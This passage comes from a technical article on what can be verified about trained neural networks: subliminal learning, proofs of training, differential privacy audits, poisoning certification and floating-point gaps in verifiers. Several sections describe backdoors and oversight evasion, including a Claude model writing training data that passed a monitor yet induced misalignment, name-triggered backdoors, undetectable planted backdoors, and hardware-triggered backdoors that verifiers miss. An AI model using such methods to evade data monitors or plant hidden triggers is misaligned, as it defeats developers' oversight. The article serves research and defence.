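Here α is a scaling factor, B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the rank. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, rank 32 means training 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Developers choose the rank mainly to balance cost against quality, but it also affected how often one student's answers contained the word "wolf":

| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
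|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with "wolf" | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The figure was 8.9% before training. At rank 32, it fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on a trait. This suggests the danger is smaller, at least for the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose its method, so the explanation may not cover those models. The fragility also means that correct code guarantees less about the trained model. A developer who changes the rank to save memory can change the model's favourite animal, even though the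 code implements the algorithm correctly in both runs.

### Data that pass inspection

Because so much depends on the data, developers screen it for harmful content before training, but this screening can fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which a Claude model could, given enough attempts, write training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned.

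*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic obstacle. The researchers fine-tuned a student model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a teacher model that had been told to answer in German. All the requests for these lists came from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the student never answered in German after this training. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists to the training data, which the original model had written for other users. With these lists included, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training for longer on the first 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, so the additional lists were responsible.

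Their proposed explanation is a regression much like the two-weight model. Let x₁ be 1 if the prompt asks for a number list and x₂ be 1 if it mentions Michael, with weights w₁ and w₂. In the first data set both inputs are always 1, so the data determine only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. A preference for small weights then assigns most of the trait to the task, and little of it appears when Michael asks about something else. The harmless lists have x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and no trait, so adding them forces w₁ to be 0 and w₂ to be 1, which assigns the whole trait to the name.

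In the earlier cases, adding another kind of training example removed an unwanted ambiguity. Here it also removes an ambiguity, but the result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern with misalignment, a more worrying trait. A model trained on examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that asked for it, stayed about as misaligned as before, with 6.7% of its answers misaligned under that instruction. Mixing in harmless examples raised the figure to 15.7%. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained all the weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier, so it does not depend on LoRA.

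Inspecting examples one at a time therefore cannot be fully reliable, however good the inspector. The same 5,000 lists have no visible effect in one training set and create a backdoor in another, so their safety depends on the whole data set, the original model and the training settings.

### Proving that a run took place as declared

Outsiders who want to rely on a model also have to trust the company's description of how it trained the model. Cryptographic proofs of training could replace some of this trust. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to produce such proofs for large language models. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so a company that has published a fingerprint cannot later pass off different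 data as the original.

1. Before training, the company publishes a fingerprint of its data set, its starting weights and a precise description of one training step.
2. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate tensors, while separate devices record the traffic between its machines.
3. An auditor picks a training step and some random entries of a tensor.
4. The company reruns that step and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the chosen entries follow from the inputs it committed to. The auditor can check this proof without seeing the weights or the data.

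The proof for one entry of a matrix product covers the whole sum of products, including the rounding at each stage. Earlier systems of this kind replaced floating-point numbers with a form of exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one on the GPU. Checking the GPU's actual calculation requires training to be deterministic to the last bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total overhead for the company at roughly 2% to 10% of the cost of training.

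The auditor checks only a sample. If it checks 4,605 random entries of a tensor, the chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of them is about 10⁻²⁰ (0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵), but the chance of finding a fault that affects one entry in a million is less than 0.5%. The design is also unfinished. Its inventors list 13 open problems and think a working prototype would take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so it could not have certified the stage that introduced the goblins.

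Even a complete system would certify only that the declared training procedure was carried out. It could expose a company that secretly used other data, skipped part of the training or presented another model's weights as the result, but it would not show that the declared procedure was a good one. If the description of the training step contained the error of averaging averages, a faithful run would pass. Both runs of the two-weight model would also pass, although one resulting model predicts 0 for (1, −1) and the other predicts 2. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that their proof of the first step establishes nothing about what the model learns.

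They do propose additional certificates for facts about the run, such as a limit on the computing power used or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase. A company could also prove that a public classifier flags only a small share of its data as harmful. That certificate is only as reliable as the classifier, which would flag nothing in Clarke and colleagues' number lists.

The company also chooses the starting weights, which leaves another gap. Someone who wants the two-weight model to predict 2 for (1, −1) can start it at (2, 0). Anyone can see the result by reading the two weights, but in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a larger model can hide such a choice. Their first result assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A malicious trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier, and no one who has realistic computing power and can only query the model will find an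 input on which it differs from the honest version. A proof of execution could catch this trainer, because adding the backdoor is a step outside the declared training.

Their second result covers certain simple networks that use random features, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The trainer follows the training algorithm faithfully on untampered data and manipulates only the random numbers. Even an inspector with all the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell the resulting model from a clean one. The run would also pass a proof-of-execution check that took the trainer's random numbers as given. An auditor could prevent this attack by having the random numbers come from a source the trainer does not control, but the trainer could still plant a backdoor through the data.

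## Which properties of the model follow from the code alone?

A property of the learned model follows from the code if it holds for every set of weights the code could produce. A property that concerns probabilities must hold for the distribution of weights that results from the random choices in training. The clothing classifier produces ten scores per picture whatever its weights, so this property follows from the code. Its ability to recognise sneakers does not, because some weights make it label every picture "Bag".

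The simplest proofs hold for any real-valued weights, so the data, the seed and bugs in the optimiser cannot invalidate them. Other properties depend on the training algorithm, and some also depend on the data set.

### Guarantees from the architecture

We can easily prove from the code alone that the probabilities softmax produces are positive and add up to 1, because each is the exponential of one score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The proof holds for any scores, so the weights don't matter, but it does not show that the probabilities are accurate.

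A less obvious example is a monotonic network. Suppose a bank wants a credit model in which a higher income never lowers the score. The programmer can store tables V₁ and V₂ and use the squares of their entries as weights:

f(x) = V₂² · max(0, V₁²x + b₁) + b₂.

If one input rises by d, each sum inside the maximum changes by d times a square, so it cannot fall. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the middle values cannot fall either. The score adds up the middle values, each multiplied by a square, so it cannot fall. This holds for all V₁, V₂, b₁ and b₂, so training cannot break the guarantee. Adding a penalty for negative weights to the loss would be weaker, because training could still end with a few negative weights if they reduced the rest of the loss enough.

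Two other constructions work in the same way:

| Wanted property | Construction | Why it holds for all weights |
|---|---|---|
| A picture x and its mirror image m(x) get the same scores | f(x) + f(m(x)) | Mirroring x only swaps the two terms |
| A steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees either way | 30 · tanh(f(x)) | tanh always lies between −1 and 1 |

A programmer can also leave the network unchanged and add a module that checks each output and changes it if it breaks a rule. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022) proved in *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* that, for common classification tasks, adding such a module does not increase one standard kind of bound on generalisation error.

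All these guarantees require someone to write the rule as a formula or a program. They can also reduce accuracy. If a higher income sometimes goes with a higher risk in the bank's data, a monotonic network cannot learn that pattern.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Call two data sets adjacent if one of them contains a single example that the other lacks. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent data sets A and B and every set S of possible results,

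P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε is 0.21 and δ is negligible, adding or removing one training example can make a training result at most 1.23 times as likely. Someone who sees the weights can therefore learn little about whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Nobody can check this by inspecting one set of weights, because differential privacy is defined by how likely training results are with and without an example.

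Ordinary gradient descent gives no such guarantee, since one strange example can have an enormous gradient. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) changes each update in two ways:

1. It clips each example's gradient separately to a maximum length C.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a normal distribution to the sum.

Clipping ensures that one example moves the sum by at most C, whatever the example and the current weights are. The noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Suppose C is 1, the noise has standard deviation 5, and t is the position of the noisy sum along the direction of the shift. Without the example, t has mean 0, and with it the mean is at most 1. For the largest shift, the probability density of t without the example divided by the density with it is e^((1 − 2t)/50). This ratio exceeds e^0.5 only if t is below −12,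 which has a probability of 0.8% without the example. The same calculation works with the two densities swapped, so this update is (ε, δ)-differentially private with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.008. In practice, people aim for a much smaller δ, such as 10⁻⁵, and use composition theorems to add up the privacy loss over all updates.

This argument makes no assumption about the data, so the guarantee depends on whether the code clips and adds noise correctly. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a published program that trained a handwritten-digit classifier to 98.9% accuracy. Its developers claimed an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 10⁻⁵.

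Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled one picture and drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with this picture in the data and 100,000 without it, then guessed that a model had seen the picture if its loss on the picture was below 2.64. This rule picked out 4,922 of the models that had seen the picture and 174 of those that had not. The ratio is about 28, but the claimed guarantee allows only about 1.23. After a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79.

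The cause was a mistaken division by the batch size, 4,096. The loss was an average over the batch, so the program divided each example's gradient by 4,096 before clipping it. The developers assumed that the division came after clipping, so they divided the maximum effect of one example by 4,096 again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Less noise makes a model more accurate, so an accuracy test would have made the faulty program look better than a correct one.

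Similar mistakes are common. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) examines a program that clips the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. One huge gradient can then dominate the average, and the audit showed that ε was above 35, not the claimed 1.27. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), Cebere, Erb and colleagues checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They ran each program on two adjacent data sets with the same random numbers and compared the resulting change inside the program with the maximum the code declared.

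An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm it, because an example that nobody tried might reveal more. A proof covers all examples. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, which Amazon Web Services uses. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean and includes verified programs for generating the noise. According to Cebere and colleagues, few developers use formal verification for privacy, because they would have to rewrite their programs in specialised languages.

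Even a perfect privacy guarantee implies nothing about the model's quality, because a program that ignores its data and returns random weights has an ε of 0.

### Following many data sets through training

Suppose a developer suspects that an attacker has added up to n harmful examples to the training data, but doesn't know which ones. The developer could retrain the model without each possible group of up to n examples and check whether a prediction ever changes, but the number of runs quickly becomes too large to be feasible. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, calculate that removing up to two examples from a set of 13 requires 92 runs. Removing up to ten from a set of 1,000 requires about 10²³.

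The tool Antidote uses abstract interpretation to cover, in one run, every data set that results from removing up to n examples from a data set T. It represents all of these data sets by the pair (T, n). The model is a decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of tests to it.

In Antidote's small example, each of the 13 points has a number and a colour. The best question for splitting them is whether the number is at most 10. Seven white points and two black ones satisfy this, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white with probability 7/9. Antidote first proves that this question is still best, or tied for best, whichever two points are missing. It then bounds the probability of white, which ranges from 5/7 if the two missing points are white to 1 if they are the two black ones. White stays more likely than black throughout this range, so removing up to two points cannot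 change the prediction.

Drews and colleagues also used 13,007 pictures of the digits 1 and 7. For decision trees two questions deep, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would stay the same if an attacker had added up to 64 of the pictures. The analysis covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible data sets and took about 800 seconds per prediction. For one test picture, the proof allowed for 192 added pictures.

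The description (T, n) can lose precision at each question. Suppose nine points remain, one may be missing, and Antidote cannot determine which of two questions is best. Each question leads to a group of five points, and the groups share one point. If Antidote merges the groups into one description, that description has nine points, of which up to five may be missing. A more precise version keeps the groups separate, but needs more time and memory.

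Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do the same for neural networks. Their method keeps an interval for every weight. Each interval starts as a single point because the seed fixes the initial weights. At each update, the method bounds the gradient over all weights in the current intervals and all permitted changes to the batch. It then subtracts the learning rate times these bounds to get new intervals. The final intervals contain every model that training could have produced under the permitted changes. If every model in these intervals classifies a picture as a sneaker, the attacker cannot change that prediction.

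The intervals never get narrower, because each update adds the width of the gradient's interval times the learning rate. A model with a single weight w shows how large the effect can be. Let the loss be the average of ½(w − y)² over 100 labels y, half of them 0 and half 1, and suppose one label may be wrong. The average label ȳ then lies between 0.49 and 0.51. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update is

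w − 0.1 · (w − ȳ) = 0.9w + 0.1ȳ.

The true range of w can therefore never become wider than 0.02. But the interval calculation treats w and the gradient w − ȳ as independent, much like the false alarm about x − x·x. If the interval for w has width d, the next one has width d + 0.1 · (d + 0.02):

| Updates | True width of the range | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.3 |
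| 100 | 0.020 | 276 |

After 100 updates, the interval is too wide to be useful, even though the wrong label has little effect. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of width. The method picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, but a real attacker has to choose the same n examples for all of them. More layers and higher learning rates also widen the intervals. Larger batches narrow them, because a fixed number of bad examples then has less effect on the average.

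Sosnin and colleagues therefore got useful results mainly with small networks, large batches and few passes through the data. In larger networks, they trained only the last layers. One of these networks detects eye disease in pictures of the retina, and they retrained its last layers with batches of 6,000 pictures. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch were wrong. The analysis usually less than doubled the training time. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the training program must clip gradients, as in DP-SGD, because otherwise one example could change the weights by any amount.

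Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid the widening by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. A solver then finds the worst possible attack exactly. So far this works only for linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On one set of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed at most five labels. On the same tasks, the interval methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

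These analyses need the actual data set as well as the code, and their results for neural networks hold only for one seed and one order of the examples.

### Machine-checked bounds on future accuracy

A generalisation bound limits how much better a model can do on its training data than on new data. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved such a bound in the proof assistant Coq and applied it to networks they had trained with TensorFlow.

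The proof starts with a model that someone chose before seeing the data. If m training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the model's accuracy on them exceeds its accuracy on the whole distribution by more than g with probability at most e^(−2g²m).

A trained model is different, because the program chose it to fit these examples. The proof therefore covers every model that training could have returned. If b bits are enough to describe a model, there are at most 2ᵇ of them, and the probability that any one of them has a gap above g is at most 2ᵇ · e^(−2g²m). For 99% confidence, set this to 0.01 and solve for g:

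g = √((b · ln 2 + ln 100) / 2m).

With 60,000 examples, as in the clothing data, the results are:

| Bits that describe the model | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 (chosen beforehand) | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 240 |

A gap cannot exceed 100 points, so the last row contains no information. The clothing classifier has 407,050 weights of 32 bits each, or about 13 million bits, so the bound is useless for it.

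Bagnall and Stewart kept their network small, with ten values in the middle layer and two bits per weight, for a total of 15,944 bits. It classified 92.5% of 240,000 handwritten digits correctly. From this training data, they could prove an accuracy of at least 77% on new digits, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the bound is wrong. Testing the network on 40,000 separate pictures gave a higher bound of 91%, because the network did not depend on those pictures. The bound from training data is therefore most useful when there is too little data for a separate test set.

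The theorem makes no assumption about how training works. A bug in the gradient might produce a bad model, but the model's accuracy on the training data would still be a fair guide to its accuracy on new data, within the bound. The important assumption is that training and future examples are all drawn independently from the same distribution, so the bound does not cover poisoned data, a new type of camera or a coin that has moved to another part of the level.

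*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains machine-checked bounds that depend on how well a family of models can fit random labels, rather than on the number of models. For large networks, most progress has come from compression. Before seeing the data, researchers choose an encoding that gives some models short descriptions and others long ones. The number b is then the length of the trained model's description, which can be far smaller than the memory its weights take up. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), this approach gave an error bound of 40.9% for one ImageNet classifier, which is informative because random guessing among 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

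*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models, counting each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the models with informative bounds wrote poor text. It counts tokens instead, which gives far more examples, and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion weights. These bounds apply to compressed versions of the models and concern how well they predict the next token, not how often they give harmful advice. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) deals with language models that grade other outputs.

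*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses the interval analysis of training to bound the gap between a model's average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. This bound doesn't depend on the number of bits. The gap must be small if replacing one training example can change the loss on any new example only slightly, because the model then cannot depend much on that training example. The intervals limit this change for data sets near the observed one, and a further theorem extends the result to other data sets from the same distribution. The bound is on the average gap over all such data sets, so the gap for a particular model can be larger.

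They applied this to small image classifiers and to a hateful-message classifier that took a language model's internal values as input. They trained the message classifier without changing the language model. The bounds were far tighter than earlier ones with the same level of proof, but like the intervals, they loosened with more layers and longer training.

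## Does a proof about the model hold for the program that runs it?

A network verifier tries to prove a claim about a network with fixed weights, such as the clothing classifier's robustness around one picture. The proof applies to the program users run only if that program computes the function the verifier analysed. Most verifiers analyse an exported copy of the network rather than the program itself, and many treat the network's numbers as real numbers.

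### From the verified copy to the deployed program

The exported copy is usually a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that lists a network's operations and weights. The claim comes in a second file, in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neither format has a formal semantics, which would define mathematically what each entry means. For example, ONNX's documentation describes convolution in a single sentence. The deployed program can differ from the verified copy at several steps:

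| Step | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Export | The exporter records the operations of one example run and misses a branch that other inputs would take |
| Preprocessing | The program scales or resizes its inputs in a way that the claim does not take into account |
| Precision | The program calculates with 32, 16 or 8 bits instead of real numbers |
| Compiler | The compiler merges layers or picks another algorithm for an operation |
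| Hardware | A parallel chip adds the same numbers in another order |

Even when all the arithmetic is exact, the range of image changes a proof covers depends on preprocessing. Suppose a verifier proves that no change of up to 0.02 per network input alters the class. If the program divides raw pixels by 255, the proof covers changes of up to five grey levels per pixel, since 5/255 is just under 0.02. If the program instead rescales pixels to the range from −1 to 1, each grey level changes the input by 2/255, so the same proof covers only two levels.

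### A decision that rounding reverses

A network with one input x and two classes is enough to show the effect of precision. Let

h = max(0, x + 16,777,216),

score A = h − 16,777,216,

score B = 0.5.

In real arithmetic, score A equals x whenever x is positive, so class A wins by at least 0.1 for every x from 0.6 to 1. A verifier that uses real arithmetic can prove this. But just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so adding x to 16,777,216 rounds back to 16,777,216. Score A becomes 0, and the program chooses class B for every x in the range, while a 64-bit version chooses class A.

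The proof would also hold for the program if the winning margin were more than twice the largest rounding error in either score. Here the margin can be as small as 0.1, while the error is as large as x itself. Trained networks rarely contain constants this large, so rounding usually changes their scores far less.

### Wrong guarantees for trained networks

Small rounding errors can still matter when two scores are nearly tied. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify. This verifier turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem, and either reports that the network is robust or returns a counterexample. They looked for wrong reports in three steps:

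1. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify only just reported the network as robust around it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this picture that came closest to changing class.
3. They changed small patches of that variation at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and kept the changes that brought it closer to another class.

Jia and Rinard tried this with 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour pictures, for five ways in which PyTorch can compute a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, the deployed program put a permitted picture in another class, although MIPVerify had reported that no such picture existed. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. These results show that someone who can choose the inputs can find failures. They don't estimate how often a guarantee fails for ordinary pictures, because Jia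 and Rinard searched for near-ties.

CROWN, a verifier that calculates looser bounds, did not report the network as robust around any of the darkened digits. But it wrongly reported robustness for another network, which Jia and Rinard had built to cause this error. To save time, verifiers often merge layers whose ReLUs are always active. In the two-class example, merging would cancel the two large constants and hide the rounding error.

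Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a small margin, such as proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but promising it only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding error. They suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.005, the program can recover the exact result by rounding to the nearest multiple.

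### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the resulting interval is certain to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this interval may still not contain the result the deployed program returns.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result of 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds from left to right gets the interval [2, 2], because every intermediate result is exact. A program that starts with 2²⁴ rounds away each 1 it adds and returns 0.

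Szász and colleagues used similar sums to hide backdoors in a digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.11%. The sum detects the precision or the order of addition, and in an environment that triggers the backdoor, accuracy falls to 0.11%. The trigger is the machine and its software, so the pictures can be ordinary. On a GPU with PyTorch, one of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

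They then tested ten verifier configurations on 100 pictures per network:

| Backdoor trigger | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Another precision | 10 of 10 |
| Another order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Another order, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Another order, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The hardest order-based backdoor never became active in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so it is a possible danger that has not been observed. All these networks were deliberately constructed, so the results give little evidence of how often rounding harms an honestly trained network. They still matter to anyone who relies on a verifier when deciding whether to accept a network from a stranger.

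Interval bounds cover the program's result if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the program and uses the same precision and rounding rules. This requires a program that always adds in the same known order. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest or highest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that this is too hard to do exactly for long sums.

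### Giving the C code to a software verifier

C code specifies the order of operations and the types of numbers, so a general software verifier can analyse details that ONNX leaves out. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) collects 32 networks in C with 607 claims to check. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) extends the collection to 912 tasks, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights.

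One task concerns SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU. Over the reals, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of 15.00000286 is about 0.93749994, because the program rounds the divisor up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381. A credit model that uses SoftSign and is monotonic over the reals could therefore lower someone's score very slightly when their income rises.

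Rounding can also remove a counterexample. Manino and colleagues took 208 tasks from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, for which verifiers had found counterexamples. In two of these tasks, none of the counterexamples disproved the claim when the researchers ran the C version.

Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no answer on the rest.

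| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average share solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions, such as eˣ | 58 | 16% |
| Networks built or trained for the benchmark | 380 | 6% to 10%, depending on the type |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% |
| Probability networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% |

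CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but it also reported 121 errors that did not exist. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no wrong answers. All the benchmark's authors help to develop ESBMC, though they did not change it for this test. The tasks ESBMC solved mainly involved the smallest networks, and included six of the 96 tasks in which a network approximates a polynomial. By contrast, some network verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons.

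Software verifiers have difficulty partly because they must represent every rounded operation exactly, which produces very large formulas. They also need a specification of how functions such as eˣ round, which the C standard leaves to each implementation. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one mathematical library, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and its correct answers from 371 to 354. Three other tools, including ESBMC, gave more wrong answers with the library than without it.

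Progress has been uneven. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers, many because a faulty algorithm declared unsafe programs safe. After the first NeuroCodeBench exposed such errors, the 2024 version gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

A successful proof of this kind covers rounding, the order of operations, infinities and NaN. With other specifications, the same tools can look for memory errors, such as reading outside an array. But a converter produced the C code from an exported network, so the code can still contain a fault from the export. The proof also assumes that the C compiler and the processor work correctly, and it doesn't apply if the deployed program runs different code on a GPU.

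### TorchLean: one graph for running and proving

TorchLean, the Lean framework with tensor shapes in its types, reduces the number of separate copies of a network. A programmer defines the network once, and TorchLean translates it into a graph of operations. George and colleagues use the same graph to run the network, calculate gradients, derive bounds and state theorems. Each operation in the graph has a mathematical definition that works with several kinds of number.

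The graph represents the ideal network when evaluated with real numbers, and gives output bounds for a whole range of inputs when evaluated with intervals. TorchLean also has a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, including infinities and NaN, and a simpler model that calculates each result exactly and then rounds it. George and colleagues proved that the two models agree on basic arithmetic as long as all results are finite. A theorem must specify which arithmetic it uses, because "class A always wins" is true of the two-class network above over the reals but false in the 32-bit model.

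George and colleagues demonstrate TorchLean on three problems:

- **Robustness.** A classifier with a single layer identifies digits from pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. It classified 349 of 360 test pictures correctly, and a checker written in Lean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.
- **Control.** One network steers a physical system, and another computes a quantity, much like energy, that should keep falling until the system is stable. Bounds on that quantity and its rate of change can establish stability for a whole region. Searching for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's model of 32-bit arithmetic, or some 80,000 times as long.
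- **Physics.** A network approximates the solution u of an equation for fluid flow, u_t + u · u_x − ν · u_xx = 0, where the subscripts denote derivatives. TorchLean bounds u and its derivatives, and combines these bounds to limit how far the left-hand side can be from zero.

A more demanding test used 30 robustness problems from VNN-COMP, on networks that classify handwritten digits. In Lean, plain intervals solved none of them, and a method based on CROWN solved six. An outside solver found strong enough bounds for 13, but George and colleagues count such results only after the Lean checker has recalculated them. These checks used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed, but Lean's logic does not define how those numbers behave, so the six results are weaker than theorems that Lean has checked in full.

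According to George and colleagues, TorchLean now works with FloatLib, a library that can prove bounds on rounding error for many operations and precisions. For a block of a language model, it can do this given bounds on the weights and intermediate values. Such bounds could supply the missing half of a robustness proof, by showing that the winning margin is larger than the possible error. Several links between the proof and the running program still depend on trust:

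| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Gradients of TorchLean's operations, over the reals | Proved, under stated conditions such as non-zero divisors |
| Bounds from outside solvers | Recalculated by a checker, which needs its own proof of soundness |
| A graph captured from a PyTorch or JAX program | Checked for structure and types, but not proved to match the program |
| The 32-bit model and the actual processor | Assumed to agree |
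| GPU routines | Outside the proofs |

Certigrad's theorem applied only to real numbers, so TorchLean's models of floating-point arithmetic are a clear advance. But both systems depend on outside libraries for fast calculation.

### Would a single language close the gap?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that verifying networks has become a problem of programming-language design. Ideally, they would write the training code, the network and the claims about it in one language with dependent types. Nobody could then apply a theorem about real numbers to a floating-point program without proving that floating-point numbers have the properties the theorem needs. Fast libraries would need proofs too, or the compiler would have to generate equivalent code from the specification.

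Cordeiro and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon, because existing tools have a large head start and checking such detailed types is slow. As a more realistic first step, they propose one specification language that passes tasks to existing tools through precisely defined interfaces. A prototype called Vehicle lets users describe how physical quantities become network inputs, and connects a verifier's result to a proof about the larger system. This helps with preprocessing, but in their comparison, defining the interfaces does not close the gap between the verified network and its implementation.

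TorchLean is close to their ideal but also supports their doubts about that ideal, since its most precise arithmetic is slow and the proofs don't cover its fast GPU code. Developers can also make the deployed program easier to verify, for example by using integers in the network, because integer sums come out the same in any order as long as they fit the format. Verifiers built for real numbers cannot analyse such a network directly, but researchers have built others that can.
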